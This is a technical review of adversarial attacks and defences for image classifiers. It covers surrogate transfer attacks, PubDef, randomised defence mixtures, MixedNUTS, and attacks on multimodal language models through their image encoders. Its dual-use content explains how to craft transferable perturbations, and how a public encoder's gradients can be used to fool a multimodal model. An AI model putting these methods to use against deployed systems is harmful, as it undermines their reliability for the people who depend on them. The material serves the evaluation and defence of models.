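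The PGD figure is doubtful too. Naseem and colleagues used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. The same settings made ADP look 48% robust when its true robustness was zero. They did not run AutoAttack or MORA. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images, but it has no fixed budget, so the success rate means little without knowing how much the attack changed the images.

The comparison did not include an adversarially trained network of any size, but it did include single students, which show how much the ensemble contributes. PGD, the strongest fixed-budget attack in the test, fooled a single student on 87.8% of images on average and the ensemble of three on 88.7%, so the ensemble gave no extra protection against it. The ensemble raised clean accuracy from 90.7% to 91.8% but took three times the computation.

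## Attacks that transfer from public models, and defences built against them

Diversity training reduces transfer between networks that a defender trains together. An attacker who doesn't know a system's weights can also use other people's published networks as surrogates for it.

### What this attacker can and cannot do

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines such an attacker as one with full access to every public model for the same task and to every known transfer attack. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network, because they lack suitable data or because the work would cost more than the attack is worth. They can send finished images to the target, but not the long series of trial images that a method like Square Attack needs.

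An operator can enforce these limits with ordinary security measures, which include keeping the weights secret, returning a label without probabilities, capping the number of queries and watching for suspicious query patterns. None of these measures stops an attacker from submitting a single image prepared elsewhere, so Sitawarin and colleagues wanted the network itself to resist such images.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker trains no models. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests of gradient diversity, the attacker trained five surrogate models. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined, well-funded attacker could also train surrogates, for example by collecting images and using the target model to label them.

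### Attacking several surrogates at once

Attacking several surrogates together favours perturbations that do not rely on the quirks of any one of them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and described three ways of combining surrogates. The first such attack averaged the surrogates' probabilities, and later ones averaged their logits or their losses. Let p_k be the probability that surrogate *k* gives to the correct class *y*, and z_k its logits. With *K* surrogates, the attack tries to raise one of these:

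- averaged probabilities: −log( (1/K) Σ p_k )
- averaged logits: −log( softmax( (1/K) Σ z_k )_y )
- averaged losses: −(1/K) Σ log p_k

The choice of what to average affects which surrogates the attack concentrates on. Suppose there are two classes, and the first of two surrogates still gives the correct class a probability of 90%, while the attack has already pushed the second down to 1%. For a small change in surrogate k's logits, the averaged loss changes in proportion to 1 − p_k, where p_k is the probability that surrogate gives the correct class. This is 0.1 for the first surrogate and 0.99 for the second, so the attack concentrates on the one that is already wrong. Averaged probabilities change in proportion to p_k(1 − p_k), which is 0.09 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so the attack concentrates on the one that is still right. Averaged logits give the two equal weight. The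 difference seems to matter less in practice, since Sitawarin and colleagues found that all three usually performed about equally well.

A simple model shows why agreement among surrogates is a sign that an attack will transfer. In this model, every network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2 that points in a random direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between two networks' gradients is about 0.2. Averaging the gradients of *K* surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part to 2/√K. With four surrogates, the cosine between their average and the gradient of an unseen network rises to 0.32. As the number of surrogates grows, the cosine approaches a limit of 0.45, because averaging them doesn't reproduce the target's private part.

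A direction that raises the loss of every surrogate therefore probably lies mostly in the shared part. But the target may not have what the surrogates share. For example, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, may have common weaknesses that a transformer lacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a basic attack on four convolutional networks fooled each of them on more than 99% of images but fooled a standard vision transformer on only 32%.

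### How often attacks transfer

Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers use different models and settings. Wang and colleagues therefore reran the attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times what is usual for ImageNet. Most of the attacks used a single surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50. The targets included three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems.

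The table shows four of the attacks, with results averaged over each group of targets. The plain iterative attack is essentially PGD without a random start. The momentum version follows a running average of past gradients. MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high even when the image changes slightly, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

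| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

With the older attacks, transformers look about twice as hard to fool as convolutional networks. With OPS the gap is only four points, so much of the transformers' apparent resistance came from weak attacks. The gap also disappears when the surrogate is a transformer. The TGR attack, run on a vision transformer, fooled the four convolutional networks on 68.9% of images on average and the three other transformers on 68.5%. This comparison may overstate the transformers' relative resistance, because two of the convolutional targets, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, are old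 or small networks that may be easy to fool.

The success rate in the last column counts every image that the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 40% even under the weakest attacks, so most of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes. Only the stronger attacks clearly caused additional errors.

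When Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional surrogates instead of one, its average success rate against transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. More elaborate ways of combining surrogates added less. Across all 13 models, plain averaging succeeded on 66.8% of images, while the four methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients during the attack scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. These results hardly support the review's conclusion that such adjustments work better than plain averaging. The best ensemble attack, at 74.1%, instead sampled many variants of one surrogate. OPS scored 91.2% with a single ResNet-50, although it was not tested with an ensemble in this comparison.

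Forcing a target to give a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error. Wang and colleagues tested nine targeted attacks that transform the image, using 300 steps instead of ten. The best had an average success rate of 56.6% across the 13 models, including the surrogate. Eight of the nine succeeded on at most 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network. This difficulty matters for systems that refuse to answer when their members disagree, because an attacker has to make several networks give the same wrong label.

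These numbers have changed quickly, so a defence that withstood the momentum attack may not withstand OPS. Wang and colleagues also found that the inventors of several newer attacks had not compared them with older attacks that worked at least as well, so even a recent attack may be a weak test of a defence.

### Robust models make better surrogates

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained networks make good surrogates, even though attacks on them usually fail. They took 36 network architectures with standard ImageNet training and made an adversarially trained version of each. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation.

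Testing all 72 networks against each other would have taken too long, so they chose four small architectures as surrogates (three convolutional networks and a transformer) and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, with a budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients collected along a path from a black image to the real one. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean the attacks transferred better.

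| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the gap between a target accuracy of 13.16% when both networks are adversarially trained and 32.88% when neither is. That comparison changes the target as well as the surrogate, and adversarially trained networks make more mistakes even without an attack, so it is safer to compare surrogates on the same targets. Switching from standard to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points and that of standard targets by six.

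The pattern held within and between architectures. The targets' accuracy was 9.02% when both networks were robust and convolutional, and 11.95% when both were robust transformers. The pattern probably arises because adversarial training makes networks rely less on faint patterns that differ between networks and more on visible features such as shapes. An attack on a robust network has to damage those features, which other networks also rely on. In the simple model above, adversarial training makes the shared part of the gradient larger.

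The experiment used a large perturbation budget of 16/255, which lets an attacker visibly alter shapes and textures. Networks trained to resist smaller changes may all fail in similar ways at this budget, so the experiment does not show whether robust surrogates have the same advantage at 4/255. It also used only one form of adversarial training, chosen for speed.

Still, publishing a robust model probably helps attackers by giving them a better surrogate, and the model's own robustness score doesn't measure this. Awad and colleagues propose that evaluations also measure how well attacks on a model transfer to others. Withholding robust models would keep outside researchers from getting the weights they need to check robustness claims. It also might not stop attackers, who can already download many such models from RobustBench or, with enough resources, train their own. It is more practical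 for a developer who publishes one robust model and secretly uses a similar one to test the secret model with attacks made on the public one. The result also suggests that adversarially trained networks have more weaknesses in common than ordinary networks do, which is bad news for ensembles of them.

### Training against public models

If attackers work from public models, a defender can download the same models and train against attacks generated from them. Sitawarin and colleagues describe this as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a network to classify the image.

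In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate network against each possible attack and chooses among them at random. With four attacks, made using four surrogates and one algorithm, accuracy averaged 73.0% when the attacker and defender each used their best random strategy. A single network trained against all four attacks did much better, scoring between 90.4% and 96.3% on each.

PubDef, the resulting defence, trains one network to minimise

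L(f(x), y) + Σ π_i · L(f(x_i), y)

where *x* is the clean image, x_i is the version made by attack *i*, and π_i is the weight on that attack. In practice, choosing one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as anything else. The formula resembles adversarial training, but the attacked images come from other networks and do not depend on the weights of the network in training. The defender can therefore make them once, in advance. By the estimate of Sitawarin and colleagues, a 50-epoch run takes about half as much time as ordinary adversarial training.

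Training against every public model would be slow and proved unnecessary. The surrogates' training method mattered most, so the defender picks one surrogate from each of four groups: standard networks, networks robust to ℓ∞ attacks, networks robust to ℓ2 attacks, and networks robust to natural corruptions such as blur. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2 group lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption group lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one.

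The tests paired each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 attacks. The table lists accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same architecture | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
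| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9%, 66.7% | 63.9%, 39.1% | – |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6%, 59.6% | 6.3%, 2.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

PubDef beat adversarial training by a wide margin on both measures. It also beat TRS and DVERGE, two diversity methods from the previous section that need several networks. DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10 and barely learnt CIFAR-100.

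PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, and those were all PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks it had trained on and 88.6% under the worst of the others. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. However, the defender had some prior knowledge of these other attacks, because when choosing surrogates, Sitawarin and colleagues checked a first version against attacks from all the public models and replaced one surrogate each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

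PubDef's developers think it generalises because transferred perturbations are less varied than they look. Perturbations made on networks from the same robust group had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23, whereas random directions would give a value near zero. This would also explain why, surprisingly, attacking four surrogates at once, one from each group, was less effective than the best attack on a single surrogate. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7% under the ensemble attack and 88.6% under the single-surrogate attack. Averaging the surrogates favours the directions they have in common, which PubDef had probably learnt to resist.

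Against an attacker who has the weights, PubDef is no better than an undefended network, because PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. PubDef is also weak against an attacker who can send many queries. After 1,000 queries from Square Attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each input raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but cut PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removes most of its advantage on clean images.

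The transfer results are also out of date. All 11 algorithms date from 2023 or earlier, and the strongest on ImageNet was a combination built partly on Admix. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Admix alone averaged 56.6% and OPS 91.2%. PubDef may hold up against OPS too, since it copes well with unfamiliar algorithms, but it needs retesting before anyone relies on the 2023 figures.

### Choosing at random among different defences

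PubDef worked better as one network than as a random choice among specialists, but those specialists were all of the same type. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) covers defences that work in very different ways. One applies random transformations to the image. Another runs an attack on a second network, then classifies the result. Others use adversarial training, in one case with synthetic images from a diffusion model. The paper also covers spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses.

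They first measured transfer between the defences. They chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every defence classified correctly, attacked each defence with the strongest of three attacks, and tested the resulting images on all the others. Transfer was often very low. Two adversarially trained networks correctly classified more than 99% of the images made to fool a defence with one random transformation. But similar defences shared weaknesses. The defence with one random transformation correctly classified only 18.6% of the images made to fool the version with ten.

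When attacks transfer poorly between defences, it helps to choose a defence at random for each image, because the attacker doesn't know which one to attack. Suppose defence A is 30% accurate under attacks on A and 90% under attacks on B, while defence B is 50% accurate under attacks on B and 95% under attacks on A. B alone guarantees 50% accuracy. If the defender uses A with probability 0.43 and B with probability 0.57, the average accuracy is about 67% whichever one the attacker targets.

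Suppose the attacker has a third option, a joint attack that leaves A with 40% accuracy and B with 55%. The same mixture is only 49% accurate against this attack. The defender now does best by using B about 91% of the time, which guarantees about 54% accuracy. The joint attack removes most of the gain from randomising, even though it is weaker against each defence than an attack aimed at that defence alone.

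With more defences and attacks, the method puts the accuracy of every defence under every attack into a table *R* and finds probabilities λ that solve

maximise r, where Σ_d λ_d · R(d, a) ≥ r for every attack *a*

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and the networks don't need retraining. The defender can also draw several defences at a time and let them vote. In the most successful version, the system refuses to classify an image if labels tie for the most votes.

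The best single defence on CIFAR-10, the network trained with diffusion images, had a robust accuracy of 70%. The mixture with refusals reached 88%, a gain of 18 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the gain was 27 points. These results count the mixture's refusals as successes, whereas the single network has to answer every time. The option to refuse also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.2 points.

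Mahmood and colleagues score each system by the average of its clean and robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single network scored 47.25%, the best mixture without refusals 49.30%, and the mixture with refusals 56.60%. Choosing among the defences therefore added about two points, and refusing to answer added about seven more.

The headline gains are also for an attacker who picks one attack and uses it on every image. In a second test, the attacker knew the mixture's probabilities and could pick the best attack for each image. The table shows the average of clean and robust accuracy for each test.

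| System and attacker | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network, one attack for all images | 83.15% | 47.25% |
| Mixture with refusals, one attack for all images | 88.55% | 56.60% |
| Mixture with refusals, best attack for each image | 76.00% | 46.75% |
| Best mixture with equal probabilities, best attack for each image | 57.55% | 38.05% |

Optimising the probabilities works better than choosing uniformly. But against the stronger attacker, the optimised mixture scored lower than the single network had against the attack that worked best on it. If the mixture's clean accuracy stayed about the same, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to about 63%. Mahmood and colleagues left single networks out of the second test. A single network would probably lose accuracy there too, though perhaps not much, since an attack aimed directly at it is usually the strongest.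 The evidence therefore does not show that the mixture is better than its best member when the attacker adapts to each image.

The attacks may also have been too weak. Up to eight defences voted together, but the attacker had joint attacks only on every pair of defences, not on larger groups. Mahmood and colleagues explain that their joint attack worked poorly on more than two networks and that attacking larger groups would have taken too much computation. A better joint attack could lower the mixture's score further.

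A joint attack can make undefended networks agree on a wrong label. On Tiny-ImageNet, a system of undefended networks kept 83% robust accuracy, counting refusals as successes, against an attack that only tried to cause errors. A second version of the attack pushed the networks towards a wrong label that one of them had already chosen, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The defences in the full mixture are harder to push towards a shared wrong label, but the attacker can use the same strategy.

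Unlike PubDef, this mixture still works to some extent when attackers know all its weights, as long as they don't know which defences the system will draw for a particular image. The protection weakens if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, because each submission is another chance that the system will draw a vulnerable combination.

### Several image encoders in one multimodal model

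Some recent systems combine networks without a vote. A multimodal language model answers questions about an image by passing it through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. Another layer converts the features into a form the language model can process. Some designs use several encoders because each picks up different details. These designs resemble an ensemble, and one might hope that a robust encoder would protect a fragile one.

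Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much robustness depends on the encoder. They trained LLaVA, an open model with seven billion parameters, separately with different encoders. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The tests used 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The table shows results without an attack and under the strongest attack, which ran in several stages.

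| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP made robust afterwards) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Transformer with adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (adversarial training on web-scale images and text) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

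Standard CLIP had the best clean scores in this comparison but almost no robustness. FARE starts from CLIP and keeps its features close to the original ones so that it fits into existing models, but this limits how robust it can become. AdvXLCLIP-L did not have this restriction and came close to CLIP on clean images.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model did not make up for a vulnerable encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way with standard CLIP, its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under the strongest attack were still zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised scores under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions. The language model can learn to use robust features somewhat better, but it apparently can't recover information that the attack has destroyed in the encoder.

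These results make it doubtful that adding a robust encoder next to a fragile one would protect the model. When three networks vote, one that fails completely still has only one vote, and when their probabilities are averaged, it contributes at most a third of the total. There is no such limit when a model joins features. Suppose three encoders each produce one number, and the next layer adds them up and outputs "horse" if the total is positive. On a clean image, each encoder gives +1. An attack moves the two robust encoders only to +0.9 but pushes the fragile one to −5. A vote would still give "horse" by two to one, but the joined total is −3.2, so the model's output is wrong.

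A real language model does more than add up features, and it could in principle learn to ignore an encoder whose features look abnormal. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because it favours whichever features are most informative on clean images. In the table, those come from standard CLIP, the least robust encoder, so in such a design CLIP could determine the outcome under attack. Adversarial training of the whole model might teach it to rely instead on the robust encoder, a dependable source of information that LLaVA with CLIP alone lacked.

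Joined features also help an attacker who works from public models. If one of the encoders is a public network such as CLIP, the attacker can compute its gradients exactly, even when the rest of the system is secret, and use them to search for a perturbation that distorts that encoder's features as much as possible. The attack does not have to transfer to that encoder, and its success depends on how much the language model relies on the encoder's features.

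## Averaging an accurate network with a robust one

In the ensembles described so far, every member is meant to classify images correctly under attack. A mixed classifier instead combines an ordinary network, which has high clean accuracy but practically no robustness, with an adversarially trained network, which is more robust but makes more mistakes on clean images. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, averaged the class probabilities of two such networks, hoping to keep most of the first network's clean accuracy and most of the second's robustness.

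An attacker can fool the accurate network on almost any image, but the average can still be right if the robust network is confident enough in the correct class to outweigh a completely wrong prediction from the accurate one.

### The mixing formula

Let g_i(x) be the probability that the accurate network gives to class *i* on image *x*, and h_i(x) the probability from the robust network. The mixture gives

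m_i(x) = (1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x)

The mixing weight α ranges from 0, which uses only the accurate network, to 1, which uses only the robust network. Neither network needs further training, and an operator can change α at any time.

The idea grew out of an earlier method for two-class problems, which corrected a classifier's output with a nearest-neighbour classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by finding the most similar training image. Such classifiers are fairly robust but only about 35% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Bai and colleagues replaced them with a robust neural network. The earlier method also weighted the correction by the size of the classifier's gradient. Bai and colleagues tried several such weights and found that a constant worked best.

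Bai and colleagues average probabilities instead of logits because a logit has no upper limit. Suppose the robust network has a weight α of 0.8, the accurate network has a weight of 0.2, and the only classes are "horse" and "truck". Given an attacked image of a horse, the accurate network outputs logits of 0 for "horse" and 50 for "truck", while the robust network outputs 5 and 1. The averaged logits are 4 for "horse" and 10.8 for "truck", so the mixture is wrong. With probabilities, the accurate network can add at most 0.2 to either class, and the mixture correctly gives "horse" about 0.79 and "truck" 0.21. Averaging probabilities also gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when Bai and colleagues tested both options on a pair of small networks.

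The mixture then outputs the logarithm of each averaged probability, because standard attack programs treat a classifier's outputs as logits and apply a softmax to them. If the outputs were probabilities, the extra softmax would flatten the gradients and make the classifier look more robust than it is. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the predicted class.

### When the robust network's answer survives

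Suppose that α is at least 1/2 and that, for every perturbation within the budget, the robust network ranks the same class *y* first, with confidence at least (1 − α)/α higher than for any other class. A short lemma shows that the mixture then also ranks *y* first for every such perturbation.

To prove it, take any image within the budget and any rival class *i*. The lead of *y* over *i* in the mixture is

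m_y − m_i = (1 − α)(g_y − g_i) + α(h_y − h_i)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i is never below −1, the value it takes when the accurate network gives class *i* a probability of 1. The first term is therefore at least −(1 − α). By assumption h_y − h_i is at least (1 − α)/α, so the second term is at least 1 − α. The sum is therefore at least zero, and class *i* cannot score higher than *y*. The two classes can tie only if the margin is exactly (1 − α)/α. The lemma requires α to be at least 1/2 because a smaller α would require a margin above 1, which is impossible.

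The proof assumes the worst about the accurate network, so knowing how the mixture works doesn't help an attacker as long as the robust network keeps its margin. A smaller required margin would need some assumption about the accurate network. If the robust network favours its predicted class over another class by less than the required margin, an accurate network that gave the other class a probability of 1 would change the mixture's prediction.

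When α is 0.8, the required margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The table shows three cases, each with the correct class and the strongest incorrect class.

| Case | Accurate network (right, wrong) | Robust network (right, wrong) | Mixture (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image, robust margin 0.40 | 0, 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.36 |
| Attacked image, robust margin 0.15 | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.44 |
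| Clean image, robust network wrong by 0.05 | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.324 |

The robust network classifies both attacked images correctly, but the average matches its answer only on the first. In the third case, the accurate network's output corrects the robust network's mistake. Raising α to 0.9 lowers the required margin to 0.11, so the average keeps more of the robust network's correct answers under attack, but also more of its mistakes on clean images. Lowering α to 0.6 raises the margin to 0.67 and has the opposite effect.

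The lemma depends on the robust network's margin under attack, which is harder to know than its margin on the original image. A Lipschitz constant connects the two. If the probability of a class has Lipschitz constant *L*, then moving the image by a distance *r* changes that probability by at most *L* · *r*. In the worst case the probability of *y* falls by L_y · r while the rival's rises by L_i · r. The mixture therefore keeps its answer for every perturbation up to the distance

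r = min over i ≠ y of [ h_y(x) − h_i(x) − (1 − α)/α ] / (L_y + L_i)

Suppose the robust network leads by 0.85 on the original image, every constant is 10, and distance is the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.8, the radius is (0.85 − 0.25)/20 = 0.03, or about 7.7/255. The robust network alone would have a radius of 0.0425, or about 10.8/255, so mixing reduces the radius by a little under a third. The formula gives no guarantee if the lead on the original image is 0.25 or less.

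Large adversarially trained networks usually have no proven constant small enough to be useful. Bai and colleagues suggest using a search similar to PGD to estimate how fast the probabilities change near each image. The guarantee then becomes an estimate, because a better search might find a faster change. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, does have a proven constant.

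### Why the robust network is confident in the right places

The mixture works well only if the robust network's correct answers under attack have large margins and its wrong answers on clean images have small ones. Bai and colleagues measured both margins on CIFAR-10, using two ResNet-18 networks and an attack budget of 8/255.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong |
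|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Accurate, 20-step PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, 20-step PGD | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Robust, AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust network has larger margins when it is right under AutoAttack (mean 0.774, median 0.933) than when it is wrong on clean images (mean 0.434, median 0.378), which is the desired pattern. The accurate network shows the reverse, with larger margins when it is wrong under attack than when it is right on clean images. Its margin when wrong under attack is 0.998, almost the worst case in the lemma, so the proof's worst-case assumption is realistic for this network.

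Adversarial training probably produces this pattern because it makes a network's probabilities change less as the image changes. The clean images that the network misclassifies tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a network with steady probabilities can't assign a very high probability to either class.

Pang and colleagues found that a robust network's confidence was a poor basis for rejecting images under attack, but the mixture uses that confidence for an easier task. Rejection requires separating right answers from wrong ones on attacked images, where the average margins are 0.768 and 0.635. The mixture has to separate right answers on attacked images from wrong answers on clean ones, and the gap between those average margins is more than twice as large.

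The medians also give a rough idea of which weights are useful. At α = 0.8, the accurate network can correct only mistakes with a margin below about 0.25, which is fewer than half of them. At α = 0.6, the limit is about 0.67, so it can correct most of the mistakes, at least where the right class is the runner-up. More than half of the robust network's right answers under attack still remain correct at this weight.

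Bai and colleagues varied α with these two networks and attacked the mixture with 20 steps of PGD. Around α = 0.5, accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. This fits the median margin of 0.933, which a mixture with α = 0.52 would already preserve. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell only gradually. When α was above 0.55, attacks transferred from either base network never did more damage than attacking the mixture directly, so they found no sign of gradient masking in this test.

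Bai and colleagues compared mixing with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training with a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. Each value of the setting requires training a new network. They mixed the most accurate and the most robust of four TRADES networks, and the mixture withstood PGD better than the networks in between at the same clean accuracy. Another training method, IAAT, matched the mixture at one point, with 89.2% accuracy on clean images and 53.7% under attack. Lowering α moved the mixture to about 92.5% and 50%, which removed 31% of the errors on clean images. These comparisons used PGD and not AutoAttack, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high for all of the methods.

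### Making the margins more useful

If the method depends on the gap between two kinds of margin, widening that gap should improve it. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) widened it without retraining either network. They first checked that robust networks with various architectures and training methods were all more confident when right than when wrong, on both clean and attacked images. Then they changed how each network's logits turn into probabilities.

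For the accurate network, they replace the probabilities with a one-hot vector, which gives 1 to the predicted class and 0 to every other. This costs almost nothing under attack, where the network's wrong answers already have margins near 1. On clean images, it slightly increases the weight of the right answers. It also reduces the mixture to a simple rule. Suppose the accurate network predicts class *k* and the robust network predicts class *y*. If they differ, the mixture outputs *y* only when

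h_y − h_k > (1 − α)/α

and outputs *k* otherwise. The system therefore needs only a label from the accurate network, which could be any classifier, including a large vision-language model.

The robust network's logits go through a transformation with three parameters, *c*, *p* and *s*:

1. Standardise the logits of each image so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the results *z*.
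2. Add *c*, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves most negative values close to zero.
3. Raise the size of each result to the power *p*, keep its sign, and multiply by *s*.

The new logit is s · |u|^p · sign(u), where u = GELU(z + c) and z is the standardised logit. The values chosen for CIFAR-10 were c = −1.1, p = 4 and s = 5. Suppose one class stands out, with a standardised logit of 2.8 against 0.77 for the runner-up and about −0.45 for the other eight classes. A softmax of the standardised logits gives a margin of 0.60, and the transformation raises it to almost exactly 1. If instead five classes compete with standardised logits of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other five are at −1, the margin is 0.02, and the transformation reduces it to less than 0.00001.

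The transformation almost never changes the robust network's prediction. The network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.27% before the transformation and 93.25% after, so any improvement in the mixture has to come from the changed margins.

### Choosing the parameters

The parameters should let the accurate network correct the robust network's mistakes on as many clean images as possible while preserving nearly all of the robust network's right answers under attack. Bai and colleagues set the minimum share of those answers to preserve, β, at 98.5% on the two CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet.

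The search starts with an attack on the robust network, using a version of AutoAttack that records the smallest margin it can find for each image, even when the label doesn't change. The program then tries eight values for each of the three parameters, or 512 combinations. For each combination it does the following:

1. Compute the transformed margins on the attacked images that the robust network gets right.
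2. Find the margin *q* that a share β of them reaches, and set α = 1/(1 + q), so that the required margin is exactly *q*.
3. Count the clean images that the robust network gets wrong with a margin of at least *q*. The accurate network can't correct these.

The program keeps the combination with the lowest count. On one graphics processor, the attack on 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet. The search took less than ten seconds on a laptop. An operator who wants a different balance can change β and repeat only the search.

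Although the chosen α on CIFAR-10 was 0.999, the accurate network can still change some predictions, because the required margin is only 0.001 and the transformation has pushed the margins of the robust network's least certain predictions below that. All three parameters for CIFAR-10 lay at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have found a slightly better combination.

The 1,000 tuning images came from the test set, which could have inflated the results. This seems not to have mattered on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy was 41.6% on the tuning images and 41.8% on the rest. On ImageNet the figures were 60.8% and 57.9%, a gap that may be due to chance in a sample of this size. On a CIFAR-100 subset, tuning with 300 images worked about as well as with 1,000, but tuning with 100 lowered robust accuracy from 41.6% to 39.5%.

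### Attacking through a step with no gradient

The one-hot step makes the system's robustness hard to test. The accurate network's output is 0 or 1 for each class and stays the same until the predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The GELU step is also nearly flat for low logits. An ordinary gradient attack would therefore make little progress, and a test that relied on one could greatly overestimate robustness.

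Bai and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for the attack to follow, a smooth mixture of three sets of probabilities:

(1 − a) · g + 0.9a · h + 0.1a · h′

*g* and *h* are the ordinary probabilities from the accurate and robust networks, and *h′* is the robust network's transformed probabilities. The weight *a* is chosen separately for the stand-in. The attack computes its gradients on the stand-in and checks whether each altered image fools the real system. Attacks should transfer well between the two systems because they contain the same two networks. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, runs directly on the real system.

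To test whether the detour around the transformation mattered, they removed the term with *h*, so that the attack had to go through the transformation in full. Measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, slightly above the robust network's own 42.67%. Square Attack also found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed, whereas it had found none with the detour in place. Both results are signs of gradient masking.

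They also tried a version, similar to BPDA, that takes the loss from the real system and the gradient from the stand-in. It was slightly weaker, but they used it for their public leaderboard entry because it works with standard attack programs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.08% under this version, which RobustBench lists as the AutoAttack score, and 69.71% under the first version, which it lists as the best known robust accuracy.

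### Results and place on the leaderboard

The table compares MixedNUTS with the two networks it combines. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The accurate networks have zero robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Accurate network, clean | Robust network (clean, robust) | MixedNUTS (clean, robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
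| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
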